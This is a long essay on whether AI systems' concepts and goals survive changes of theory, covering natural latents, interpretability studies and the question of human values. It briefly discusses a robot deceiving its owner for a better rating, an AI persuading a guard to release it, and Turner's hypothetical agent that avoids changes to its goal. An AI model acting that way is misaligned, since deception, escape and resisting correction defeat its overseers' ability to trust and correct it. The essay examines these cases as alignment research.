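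The better theory later revealed an edge case. Some hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, and heavy water, which is made with these atoms, is about 11% denser than ordinary water. Including carbon-14 in diamond hardly matters, but heavy water poisons mammals if it replaces enough of the water in their bodies. An agent supplying a town with "water" would need to recognize that heavy water doesn't qualify.

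The concept of jade was split in 1863, when the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that people had been using the word for two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of nephrite and jadeite stones. Let X₁ be a stone's density and X₂ its refractive index, which measures how much it bends light. Nephrite is about 2.95 times as dense as water and has an index of about 1.61. For jadeite, the figures are about 3.3 and 1.66. If an agent knows only that a stone is jade, the two measurements still share about one bit of information, because either one identifies the mineral. So "jade" fails mediation, while a variable that specifies the mineral satisfies both conditions for a natural latent.

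The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect a better model to distinguish the minerals, but it doesn't determine what an agent with the goal of collecting jade should then collect. The agent could collect both, which seems right if its owner wants ornaments. But Chinese carvers worked almost entirely with nephrite until jadeite arrived from Burma in quantity in the 18th century, so someone who had learned the word from their work could reasonably say that jadeite was never jade.

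The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade in 1992 to challenge multiple realizability. A million green samples are poor evidence that all jade is green if they all turn out to be jadeite. If pain is as different in different species as jadeite and nephrite are, he argued, then pain isn't a proper scientific kind either. Temperature passes Kim's test, because what physicists learn from one sample of gas at equilibrium applies to the next, whatever its molecules are doing. Whether pain passes depends on how much its physical forms have in common, so the "yes" in the table for multiple realizability must be conditional.

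### What remains of phlogiston and caloric

According to the phlogiston theory, a metal was a combination of phlogiston and a powdery substance called calx, which remained when the metal burned. Smelting supposedly worked because charcoal put the phlogiston back. Antoine Lavoisier's theory reversed this. Calx is metal combined with oxygen, and charcoal takes the oxygen away.

Some goals about phlogiston translate well into modern chemistry. An agent that wanted to put as much phlogiston as possible into some iron ore should now remove as much oxygen as possible, using the same furnace and charcoal. A natural latent explains why. Let X₁ be whether a sample shines like a metal and X₂ whether it gives off an inflammable gas in acid. For samples of iron and its calx, either test shows which of the two a sample is, and the tests have little else in common, so the latent is whether the sample is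 iron or calx. A chemist of 1770 would have called the iron "rich in phlogiston", and a modern chemist would call it "not combined with oxygen". They disagree about what the latent consists of but sort the samples in the same way.

If the agent's goal were instead about phlogiston itself, such as filling a jar with pure phlogiston, no action in the new model would count as achieving it.

Caloric causes a subtler problem. Its supporters thought heat was a weightless fluid that flowed from hot things to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. Modern physics divides caloric's role between energy and entropy. Suppose an agent has to keep the amount of caloric in an insulated tank constant. Half the tank contains gas, the other half is empty, and someone removes the partition between them. The energy stays the same, but the entropy rises by one bit per molecule, because each molecule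 could now be in either half. The agent has succeeded if caloric means energy and failed if it means entropy. Unlike the goal involving the jar of phlogiston, this one has two possible successors, and the old theory gives no reason to choose between them.

### Laudan's list and the structural reply

The philosopher Larry Laudan collected cases like these in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) to attack the view that a theory's success is good evidence that its central terms refer to real things. His list of once-successful theories included phlogiston, caloric, the crystal spheres that supposedly carried the planets, and the ether, a medium that light waves were thought to travel through. Laudan reckoned that for every successful past theory whose terms refer to something real, we could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not.

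If he is right, we shouldn't assume that a machine's concepts will last just because the machine predicts well. Defenders of scientific realism answer that many of the theories on the list were never very successful, and that we should count only those that made surprising predictions. This shortens the list, but the ether is hard to remove. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which relied on the ether, implied that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a disc's shadow. A critic called this absurd, but an experiment then found the spot.

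John Worrall's answer, in *Structural Realism* (1989), begins with the same theory. Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. When light hits glass at an angle i and continues inside at an angle r, the strength of the reflected wave relative to the incoming one is, for one direction of polarization and ignoring the sign,

sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

For light that hits ordinary window glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the ratio is about 0.30. The square of the ratio, about 9%, is the share of the light's energy that the glass reflects. Fresnel thought light was a vibration of the ether. James Clerk Maxwell later described it as changing electric and magnetic fields, and physicists eventually abandoned the ether, but Maxwell's theory yields exactly the same equation. Worrall concludes that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure,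 and that science keeps the structure. He admits that this case is unusual. Old equations more often reappear only as approximations, as Newton's do at low speeds.

The structural reply suits the natural abstraction hypothesis because a natural latent is defined by its relations to observables. But the reply only helps with goals that are about the structure. An agent that wants a window to reflect less light can keep that goal after learning that the ether doesn't exist, whereas a goal of preserving the ether would no longer refer to anything.

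The mathematician Max Newman raised another objection in 1928, against a similar view of Bertrand Russell's. If a theory claims only that some things stand in relations with a certain pattern, almost any large enough collection of things will satisfy it, because we can always define relations that fit. The objection has less force against natural latents, since X₁ and X₂ are particular observables and not just positions in a pattern. Sensor readings anchored de Blanc's maps in the same way.

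Laudan's list also consists mostly of theoretical terms. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, distinguishes these from perceptual concepts such as "dog" and "table". Perceptual concepts should last, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts probably won't last, as people have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since the ancient Greeks, but not really their concept of a dog.

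This is plausible. If it is right, the programmer of a diamond maximizer may have to choose between a definition that survives a change of theory and one that excludes fakes. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond in terms of carbon atoms and bonds is precise, but it ties the goal to a theory. "The hardest clear stone in the jeweller's shop" would still apply after almost any change in physical theory, but a fake could satisfy it much more easily.

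### AlphaZero's chess concepts

All these changes of theory happened in human minds. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human chess concepts from the activity of its network. This is good evidence for convergence without human data, although AlphaZero had the same rules and aim as human players. Many of the concepts became readable around the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

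In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. Then they looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the chosen line scored higher than the worse lines at every step (or lower, if the plan was to avoid something).

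The researchers kept a direction only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves. They trained this version on examples of the concept, then tested whether it did better on new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because they fitted AlphaZero's games no better than human games, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

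Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. The reported percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before they studied the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterwards, where "correct" means matching AlphaZero's move. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The sample is small, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may come from general practice at guessing what AlphaZero would do. Schut and colleagues also note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

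The new concepts seem to be largely unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones. One involves gaining space, restricting the opponent's pieces and provoking a small weakness that later makes it worth sacrificing the queen. Another has a strong negative relationship with king safety, which human players learn to protect early. AlphaZero still has the concept of king safety but gives it less weight. A goal of keeping the king safe would therefore still be well defined in AlphaZero's model, even though a player who wanted to win would follow it less often.

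We should be careful about generalising from concepts that were selected for being teachable. Some of the rejected directions were probably familiar ideas or flukes from a single position, but others may have been useful to AlphaZero and very hard to teach. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero is closer to an ontological crisis than the one with grandmasters. The earlier version learned in 50 rounds of training what would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play, so a later concept can fit into an earlier model. But for a goal to carry over, an earlier concept has to survive in a later model. AlphaZero's own goal was never tested this way, because the rules of chess define checkmate and learning doesn't change them.

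### Ellipses or forces

Planetary motion allows a stricter test, because we know which concepts the better theory uses. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match).

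They then gave the network a small sample of the true forces on the planets and trained it to predict the rest. The network predicted them poorly, though one that already used Newton's mechanics should have found this easy. Next they gave it forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and some of the formulas did not include distance. The same search found the correct law when they replaced the network with a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

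Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks retained the information needed to predict the next move. A goal of having more black pieces than white would have depended on an unreliable model of the board.

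Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure with orbits on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own errors, and varied how many past positions it received. The table shows how well a linear test could recover Newton's and Kepler's quantities from the resulting networks.

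| Past positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two networks with the same design and task came to rely on different concepts because one had a longer memory. This supports Harwood's claim that constraints matter. It also shows that better prediction doesn't always favour the deeper theory, since the network with the longer memory predicted more accurately over long periods. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that uses forces would do better in unfamiliar situations, which would fit Wentworth's condition that a system needs general abilities.

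However, the concepts are less separate than they look. In these simulations the sun's pull depends only on the planet's position, so both networks have all the information needed to calculate the force. The network with the longer memory doesn't store the force in a form that a linear test can read accurately. The translation theorem guarantees only that the information is present, so a programmer's linear test could fail on a model that still has it, as with the networks that Nielsen and colleagues compared.

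In the history of astronomy, the shape of an orbit lasted longer as a concept than gravitational force, even though force explained more and shape was closer to the observations. Newton's theory kept Kepler's ellipses, at least approximately. Einstein's theory then replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time, and the planets still moved in near-ellipses. An agent with a goal about the shape of an orbit would still have had a well-defined goal after both changes, while one with a goal about gravitational force would have needed a new definition after the second.

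### Concepts that change during training

A more direct way to study persistence is to follow one network as it learns. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns one list of features for several saved copies at once, so researchers can see which features the copies share and which belong to only one.

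Between the copies saved after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), many low-level features faded, while features for grammatical categories appeared and grew stronger. Some features that had responded to particular tokens were replaced by features for whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. Because the early copy had seen very little text, this is mainly evidence about how concepts form, and it doesn't show how a competent model's concepts change when it goes beyond human knowledge. Which features were found may also depend partly on the crosscoder.

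The model's features kept becoming more abstract even after its accuracy levelled off. A programmer who had located a concept in an early copy of the model therefore couldn't assume from steady test scores that the concept was still in the same place.

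## Whether human values are among the shared concepts

A machine could keep its concepts of trees and electrons through all these changes and still have no concept of fairness, dignity or suffering. Yudkowsky would not be surprised, because he counts human values and corrigibility among the reflective concepts.

### How a boundary can depend on the user

One way to spot a reflective concept is to check whether what it covers depends on who is judging, even when the world stays the same. A curry contains the same amount of capsaicin whoever eats it, but "too hot" covers more dishes for some people than for others. Yudkowsky thinks most people miss this because they project the boundary onto the environment, so being too hot seems like a property of the curry itself.

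Human values are also partly about the people who hold them. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant contrasts people with a robot that tries to minimise blue stuff in the universe, a goal that involves the robot only to the extent that it is blue. But much of what people want is about their own minds, such as being happy and free of pain, and they usually want some control over their own futures.

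Corrigibility depends partly on the owner's mind, though it seems at first to be about behaviour that anyone could observe. Paul Christiano gives the example of a robot that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning. It can tell the owner, clear up the pieces and keep quiet, or buy a replica and tell elaborate lies. The owner would like the lies least if they understood everything, but will rate the robot highest if they believe them. Christiano conjectures that the highly rated plans therefore form two separate groups, honest and deceptive. A sharp gap between the groups would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the owner's mind would still help determine which group a plan belongs to. For example, a robot that quietly throws away a dead plant is just tidying up if the owner doesn't care about the plant, but it is concealing something if the owner would have wanted to know.

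One participant in the thread replied that anyone can "unroll" a reflective concept by adding facts about the speaker. For example, "too hot" becomes "too hot for Maria". A machine could learn that concept without sharing her tastes, just as it could learn what people find easy to understand. The important question is whether it would have any reason to learn what people value.

### Predicting people

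Lucius Bushnaq, another participant, expects an efficient model of the world to contain human values as fairly explicit variables. Prices, traffic and elections all depend on what people do, so a machine that predicts them has to model what goes on inside people. People behave enough like agents that assuming they have goals is an efficient way to predict them. Bushnaq is less confident about the values people would reach after more reflection, but expects the model to contain those too. He gives the example of watching a cousin grow up, when he finds it useful to have some idea of what the cousin will come to care about.

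Someone objected that what people pursue often differs a lot from the values they say they hold. Bushnaq answered that both are useful to a predictor, because people model themselves in terms of their stated values, and these self-models affect what they do. He compared the task to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the answer. Similarly, a machine that knew what people would value on reflection could better predict their clumsy attempts to describe those values.

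Ebenezer Dukakis suggested in the same thread that an AI with no concept of "easy to understand" might not be very good at talking a human guard into releasing it, since it might choose arguments too complex for the guard to follow. So a machine that is good at manipulating people probably has at least some of their reflective concepts.

Together these replies make a strong case that capable machines will have concepts of what people want, but they are less convincing about which concepts those will be. Suppose someone buys cigarettes every day and regrets it every evening. A model in which the person wants to smoke and wants to seem sorry might predict this behaviour as well as one in which the person wants to stop and is addicted, but a machine trying to help would do opposite things under the two models. The maths analogy also assumes that there is a right answer for the students to miss.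 Bushnaq allows that there may instead be a range of valid answers, but then someone would have to choose among them.

A commenter on *What Is The Alignment Problem?*, a later post by Wentworth, similarly objects to defining alignment through "as if" descriptions of how a system turns inputs into outputs. The commenter agrees that there are real patterns to find but doubts that such descriptions will capture them. If the commenter is right, a machine might attribute a goal to people because that goal compresses their behaviour, even though they don't have it.

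### Good enough to predict, but not to optimise

Even the right concept could be too inaccurate to use as a goal. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what we want once someone optimises for it. How much this matters depends on the kind of error.

Suppose a machine scores a million plans by how much people would value them, and its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true values. If both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring plan will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by the machine's scores and about 4.6 by the true values, so people lose very little by choosing it.

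Now suppose the scores are exactly right except for one plan in 10,000, or 100 of the million, where the machine gives top marks to something people would hate. If only ten other plans deserve top marks, a machine that picks at random from the top-scoring plans will choose a terrible one 91% of the time. Yet anyone who tested its predictions on ordinary plans would find them almost perfect.

The second case seems closer to what we should worry about with values. A machine learns what people want mostly from situations that people have been in, so its worst errors are likely to concern situations that nobody has reacted to yet. A powerful optimiser is unusually able to bring about such situations. Under Bushnaq's argument, the machine has a reason to correct an error only if the error would make it mispredict something, so a mistake about a world that doesn't exist yet could last until the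 machine creates that world.

### What trained models have learned

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that in 2019 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. Language models can now explain in detail why people object to cruelty or broken promises. This is decent evidence for Bushnaq's view that predicting people requires some representation of what they care about. However, these models predict text written by people, which is where his view is most likely to hold.

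In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for convergence more directly. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Larger models made choices that matched a utility function more closely, and their utility functions were more alike. Linear probes on the models' internal activations could also predict the utilities.

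Capable models seem to converge on how they evaluate things. But the experiment measured what the models prefer, which can differ from what they think people prefer. Some models valued the lives of people from some countries more than others, which most of their makers would reject. The models' preferences may also be similar because their training data overlaps, as may be the case for pictures and captions.

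The evidence about values across cultures is less encouraging. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested whether surveys can measure which cultures' values a language model shares. Answers changed a lot with the question format. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and asking it to adopt a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects. A model could have stable concepts that surveys fail to detect, so these results don't show that the concepts are missing, but they do mean that a programmer couldn't locate them by asking the model.

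Shared vocabulary makes agreement look greater than it is. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, takes an example from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which calls for the response that most supports freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Two people can have entirely different conceptions of freedom, and the word alone doesn't settle when or how to apply it. A test of whether models share evaluative concepts would therefore have to use cases where different conceptions give different answers, such as whether a seat-belt law makes drivers less free. Agreement that slavery is wrong would reveal little, because it is consistent with almost any conception of freedom.

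### Wentworth and Lorell on what values are

If human values are a natural abstraction, someone should be able to say what they are an abstraction of. Wentworth and Lorell's *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) proposes an answer in which the brain treats its own reward signals as evidence about its values. People often say things like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and it was pretty meh," which suggests that they have beliefs about their own values and that those beliefs can be wrong.

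Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then they learn that it is made of ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their estimate of its value. When they hear that it is healthy, they raise the estimate without any new reward, because they already believed that health was valuable. Finally they reflect that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This explains the disgust without reference to their values, so they partly reverse the earlier reduction.

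A sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, asks what these beliefs are about. Nobody can meet Harry Potter, but the books and films depict him consistently enough that anyone trying to predict or compress them needs a concept of him. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are real in the same sense, to the extent that one consistent valuation compresses the brain's reward signals. They also use this to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. For example, if pregnancy alters someone's rewards for years, their values have changed. But someone who thought they wanted power, then discovers that they hate stepping on others to get it and would always have hated it, has only learned more about the values they already had.

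On this account, whether human values exist is an empirical question, and Wentworth and Lorell concede that the sceptic is "entirely correct" if reward signals don't compress well in this way. The account also makes values hard for a machine to share, because each person receives their own reward signals directly, while anyone else, including a machine, has to infer them from behaviour or brain scans.

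Readers tested the account on people who don't endorse what they enjoy. One commenter quoted the line "reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values" and imagined a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but avoids doing it, suggesting that hurting people might be a value he trades off against others. The reply was that this wasn't quite what the post meant. On the escamoles model, the sadist can ask whether something other than his values explains the pleasure. But it isn't obvious what makes one explanation a "value" and another a "built-in reaction" when evolution supplied both.

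Wentworth gave a simpler account in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025). He defined a person's values as roughly what feels "yummy" when they imagine it, and goodness as whatever society says they should value. One commenter said they sincerely value helping sick friends but find the trip to the grocery store just annoying. Steve Byrnes, a researcher who often debates Wentworth on this subject, thinks "desires" would be a better word than "values" here. He adds that people can absorb a social norm so deeply that it feels yummy too, as when a 12-year-old is enthusiastic about the clothes older teenagers wear. Wentworth was willing to count such a norm as part of a person's values once it triggers the feeling by itself.

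Another commenter asked about a sadist whose society has taught him that torturing animals is wrong. Wentworth answered that the sadist might still have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if basically everyone enjoyed torturing animals, people should, according to their own values, do a lot of it. His position is consistent, but many readers will take it as a sign that he means something different by human values than they do. Two weeks later, in *The Ambiguity Of "Human Values" Is A Feature, Not A Bug*, he called the phrase a placeholder for something he can't yet fully spell out, and said that Byrnes had given pretty compelling arguments that his attempts to do so weren't fully right.

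It is hard to argue that every capable mind will converge on a concept while the main defender of that claim is still working out what the concept is. The claim could still be true, since people used the concept of temperature for centuries before anyone could define it. The comparison is limited, though, because thermometers gave those people consistent measurements.

### Could values be a natural latent?

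Grouping observations may help values qualify as a natural latent, as it did for dogs and coin flips, even though no single choice or feeling comes close to determining a person's values. Suppose someone is equally likely to prefer tea to coffee or coffee to tea. Their mood and the price also affect them, so they choose the drink they prefer only 70% of the time. One choice reduces the uncertainty about their preference from one bit to about 0.88 bits, while a batch of 25 choices reduces it to about 0.07 bits. If the choices are independent given the preference, the preference mediates exactly between two such batches and is very nearly redundant over them, so it is approximately a natural latent.

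Real choices share many influences besides preferences. If an unwanted habit affects both batches, a latent that left it out would fail mediation, because the first batch would still help predict the second. The natural latent therefore has to combine the preference with the habit and every other stable influence on both batches. That combination is very useful for predicting what a person will do, but the person may want help overcoming part of it.

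We could instead make the division between what a person says about their values (X₁) and what they do (X₂). But a smoker's sincere wish to quit may show up in X₁ and not be clear from X₂, and redundancy covers only what can be inferred from each alone. We could also compare a person's judgements before and after long reflection, but then the values they acquire by reflecting wouldn't be redundant. To choose the division that reveals the person's real values, we have to decide what counts as evidence about values, and the theorem takes the division as given.

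For values shared by humanity, X₁ and X₂ could be two large random groups of people. Either group would show roughly how common each value is, and these frequencies might well be a natural latent. But they would describe the whole population, including its disagreements, and a machine couldn't use them as a goal until someone decided how to settle those disagreements.

All this treats values as one more variable in a person's model of the world. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) argues that values include more than the brain's explicit representations of value or reward, and can also be located in how someone lays out the possibilities. A person who never considers cheating a friend may have no stored number that makes cheating look bad, because the option doesn't arise. If some values work this way, a machine that copied a person's utilities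 into a model with many more options could lose those values, even if it copied every utility correctly.

### When the edge case is a moral question

Borderline cases are a bigger problem for values than for carbon-14. In Arbital's chimpanzee example, people and machines might agree that the animal lies between an adult human and a rock, but that wouldn't settle whether it is acceptable to keep one in a cage. American courts have had to answer a similar question, because US law treats every entity as either a person or a thing. When campaigners asked New York courts to free captive chimpanzees, the judges classed the animals as things. More knowledge of chimpanzees could have changed the judges' minds, but they would still have had to use their judgement to decide.

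Sapontzis (1981) argues in *A Critique of Personhood* that people combine at least two concepts under the word "person" and misunderstand how they are related. One way to separate them is to distinguish a description, such as being able to reason and use language, from a moral standing, such as having a right not to be harmed. Convergence is much more plausible for the description, because it helps to predict behaviour, but a goal like "protect persons" depends on the moral standing.

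Arbital's *value laden* entry explains why more examples may not fix this, using the case of a brain preserved at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. A machine that had learned "person" from people who walk and talk would have no physical reason to treat a frozen brain as one. It would have to know what people care about, and why, to work out that they want it to be careful with the brain. The hope of revival can settle this case even though it played no part in classifying the earlier examples. The entry concludes that a category that seems simple to people can still take a great deal of information to specify, even for a system with sophisticated models.

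On Bushnaq's argument, the machine could avoid this problem by predicting what people would say about the frozen brain if they thought it over. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* entry is compatible with this, since it says that an AI's goal must contain a large amount of data if the AI has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans". An AI that can keep looking at humans needs less built in, but it relies on a concept of good reflection, which is at least as reflective as "person". If people would accept one view of the chimpanzee after hearing the arguments in one order and the opposite view after hearing them in another, the machine could predict both outcomes perfectly and still have no basis for choosing which to act on.

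### Whether there is one set of values to find

The most radical objection is that there is no fact about human values for a machine's concept to match. Charlie Steiner, who worried that there are too many natural abstractions, develops this objection in a series on Goodhart's law. People don't have a utility function written in their brains, so to infer values from a human body, someone has to decide which parts count as the person, how to handle inconsistent statements and how to extend the result to new situations. Different decisions can give very different values, and nothing in the body determines which decisions to make. The final post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, grants that most familiar examples of Goodhart's law still make sense if we assume that people have true values, because in those cases people are wrong about what optimising the proxy will do.

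Wentworth has a partial reply, which is that physicists also choose how to describe a gas, but nearly every sensible choice leads to the same temperature. The dispute is then over whether sensible ways of modelling a person mostly agree about what the person wants. They probably agree about whether the person wants to be set on fire. They are less likely to agree about whether the person would want their mind copied a thousand times, and much of what a powerful machine could do is more like the second case.

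Some people hope that reflection would make the answers converge. In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and act on whatever converges. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) argues that the process is so loosely defined that nobody can be sure it converges, or that it has only one possible result if it does. The researcher Stuart Armstrong doesn't require a unique answer. He wants an AI to construct values that are reasonable extensions of human ones, instead of looking for the actual ones. That is much easier, but it gives up the main attraction of natural abstraction for values, which was that the structure of the world would determine the answer so that programmers didn't have to.

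"Human values" can mean several things. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* advises people to specify whether they mean their own preferences, those that most people share, those that people would have after reflecting, or what is morally good. Convergence on one of these wouldn't imply convergence on the others.

The concept of a value could also change. *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025) treats our present idea of values as a starting point that we expect to revise, perhaps into several concepts that work better. That idea comes mostly from familiarity with humans and may fit other minds badly. If that is right, a machine with the goal of promoting human values could face an ontological crisis about the word "values", as the owner of a jade collection did about "jade" in 1863, even if its concept of a human never changed.

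## From a shared concept to a goal the agent keeps

A machine might have exactly the concept its makers had in mind, and keep it through every improvement in its model, yet use it only to make predictions about diamonds. AIXI-atomic doesn't have this problem, because it maximises whatever utility function its programmers write. A trained network has no utility function written into its code, so somebody has to find the concept, build a goal out of it, connect the goal to whatever chooses the network's actions, and make sure the connection survives the next change of model.

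Neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth trusts training, the obvious method, to connect a shared concept to the agent's goals reliably. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky doubts that it would do so even if the intended goal has a reasonably short translation into the AI's concepts at the time of training.

### Building a goal out of concepts

A concept of diamond separates diamonds from everything else, but a goal has to rank possible futures. Suppose one plan makes ten tonnes of diamond that last a century, and another makes one tonne that lasts 10,000 years. An agent that wants the largest amount ever to exist at one time prefers the first plan. An agent that adds up the amount over time prefers the second, which gives 10,000 tonne-years against 1,000. Two agents could agree on exactly which objects are diamonds and still rank these plans differently, or disagree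 about whether two diamonds for certain are better than an even chance of five.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth guesses that giving an AI a target will be more like writing a sentence in the AI's internal language than picking a concept from a list. He suspects that "what the user intends" will be easier to write than "human values". In a discussion of someone else's proposal, he points out that an AI could already have the concept of a diamond and still have to assemble "approaching a diamond" from several parts, including a concept of itself.

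Longer sentences take more information to specify. If about twenty well-chosen examples can pick one concept from a list of a million, a sentence of ten such concepts would take about 200 examples, assuming the programmers already know the grammar. Providing that many might be feasible. But the natural abstraction hypothesis is mainly about the words, and it gives much less reason to expect that a programmer could read the grammar.

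### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's alternative to aiming by training is to edit the goal directly, which requires two assumptions. The first is that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds well enough for the AI to have an internal concept of some suitable target, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends. The second is that the AI has a general-purpose search process, a part of the network that takes in a goal and returns a plan. A satnav works this way, using the same route-finding program for every destination.

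Given very good interpretability tools, people would then do the following:

1. Find the AI's internal representation of the target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve the target.

Wentworth argues that this would remove the "inner alignment" problem, the risk that a network trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another. People would still have to choose a good target, and would probably have to repeat the procedure throughout training, while the search process was still forming, so that a badly aimed system didn't emerge first. He wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

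He adds that the AI should be competent enough to handle changes in its ontology, or the target may stop being coherent. This leaves much of the *rebinding* problem to the AI. Otherwise, a programmer would have to reconnect the search process to "diamond" whenever the representation changed.

Trained networks also may not have a search process that anyone could retarget. In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought they probably wouldn't have one. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the work is coming up with those plans.

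A rough calculation shows how much the plan generator can matter. If the value of plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten random plans is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. Suppose a generator tuned to the new goal would raise the average by five standard deviations. If a retargeted search kept the old generator, its best plan out of a million would be slightly worse than a typical plan from the tuned generator.

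Wentworth replied that good search methods generate their own shortcuts, which depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, a search method can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, wherever the exit is. He also expected a capable system to run its search process repeatedly on smaller problems, which favours a process that accepts many goals. People would only need to retarget the "outermost call", and the system could still set its own subgoals. Shah agreed that a network could work this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role.

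Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether someone with full editing access to a human brain could retarget the person. Shah expected not. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. His evidence was a colleague who, within a couple of years, had to deal with neighbours' complaints about a party, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. This shows that people can plan for almost any task they accept, but not that the brain has one place where an editor could replace whatever made the colleague accept those tasks.

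Another participant compared the plan to retargeting Stockfish, a chess program, to own as many pawns as possible. Its search would still work, but its stored endgames and much of its skill at judging positions would be useless. An AI could similarly have a concept of human values but be bad at estimating how its actions would affect them, and so might lose out to AIs with more practice at pursuing their goals. Others answered that a system as specialised as Stockfish wouldn't be the dangerous kind, and that inefficient pursuit of a good goal might be enough if there were few rivals. Both answers seem reasonable, but the second depends on how competitive the world is, which has nothing to do with abstraction.

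*Searching for Search* raises a more basic difficulty. Possible search algorithms seem far more varied than the usual examples, so researchers don't really know what to look for inside a network.

A small experiment suggests that a goal can be editable even without a neat slot. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. They found eleven channels that track the cheese's location. By editing these channels, they could steer the mouse towards places they chose, but only partly, and the network held redundant copies of the information. This is encouraging for Wentworth, but a position in a maze is much easier to write into a network than "what the user intends".

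### Would a trained agent keep caring about diamonds?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful about ordinary training. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells a detailed story in which simple rewards produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. He says he invented many of the details and doesn't expect AI to arrive this way. The AI in the story also kills everyone, which Turner allows because he is asking only whether training can give an AI a chosen goal that it keeps.

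In the story, a network first learns to predict data that includes plenty of diamonds, and then to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the network has a concept of diamond by this stage. The trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. Turner expects the rewards to build on this concept and produce something like "if there is a diamond, go towards it". He calls a learned influence of this kind a shard. The tasks become harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess, and each one ends near a diamond.

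Two mechanisms are supposed to keep the goal in place as the agent's concepts improve. Early on, every reward strengthens the diamond concept that helped to earn it, so there is little pressure to replace that concept with a stranger one. Later, the agent understands its own training and can foresee that caring less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids changes that would make it care less. Turner doesn't think anyone has to define "diamond" exactly. The agent would steer towards typical diamonds, much as people pursue things they value without defining them.

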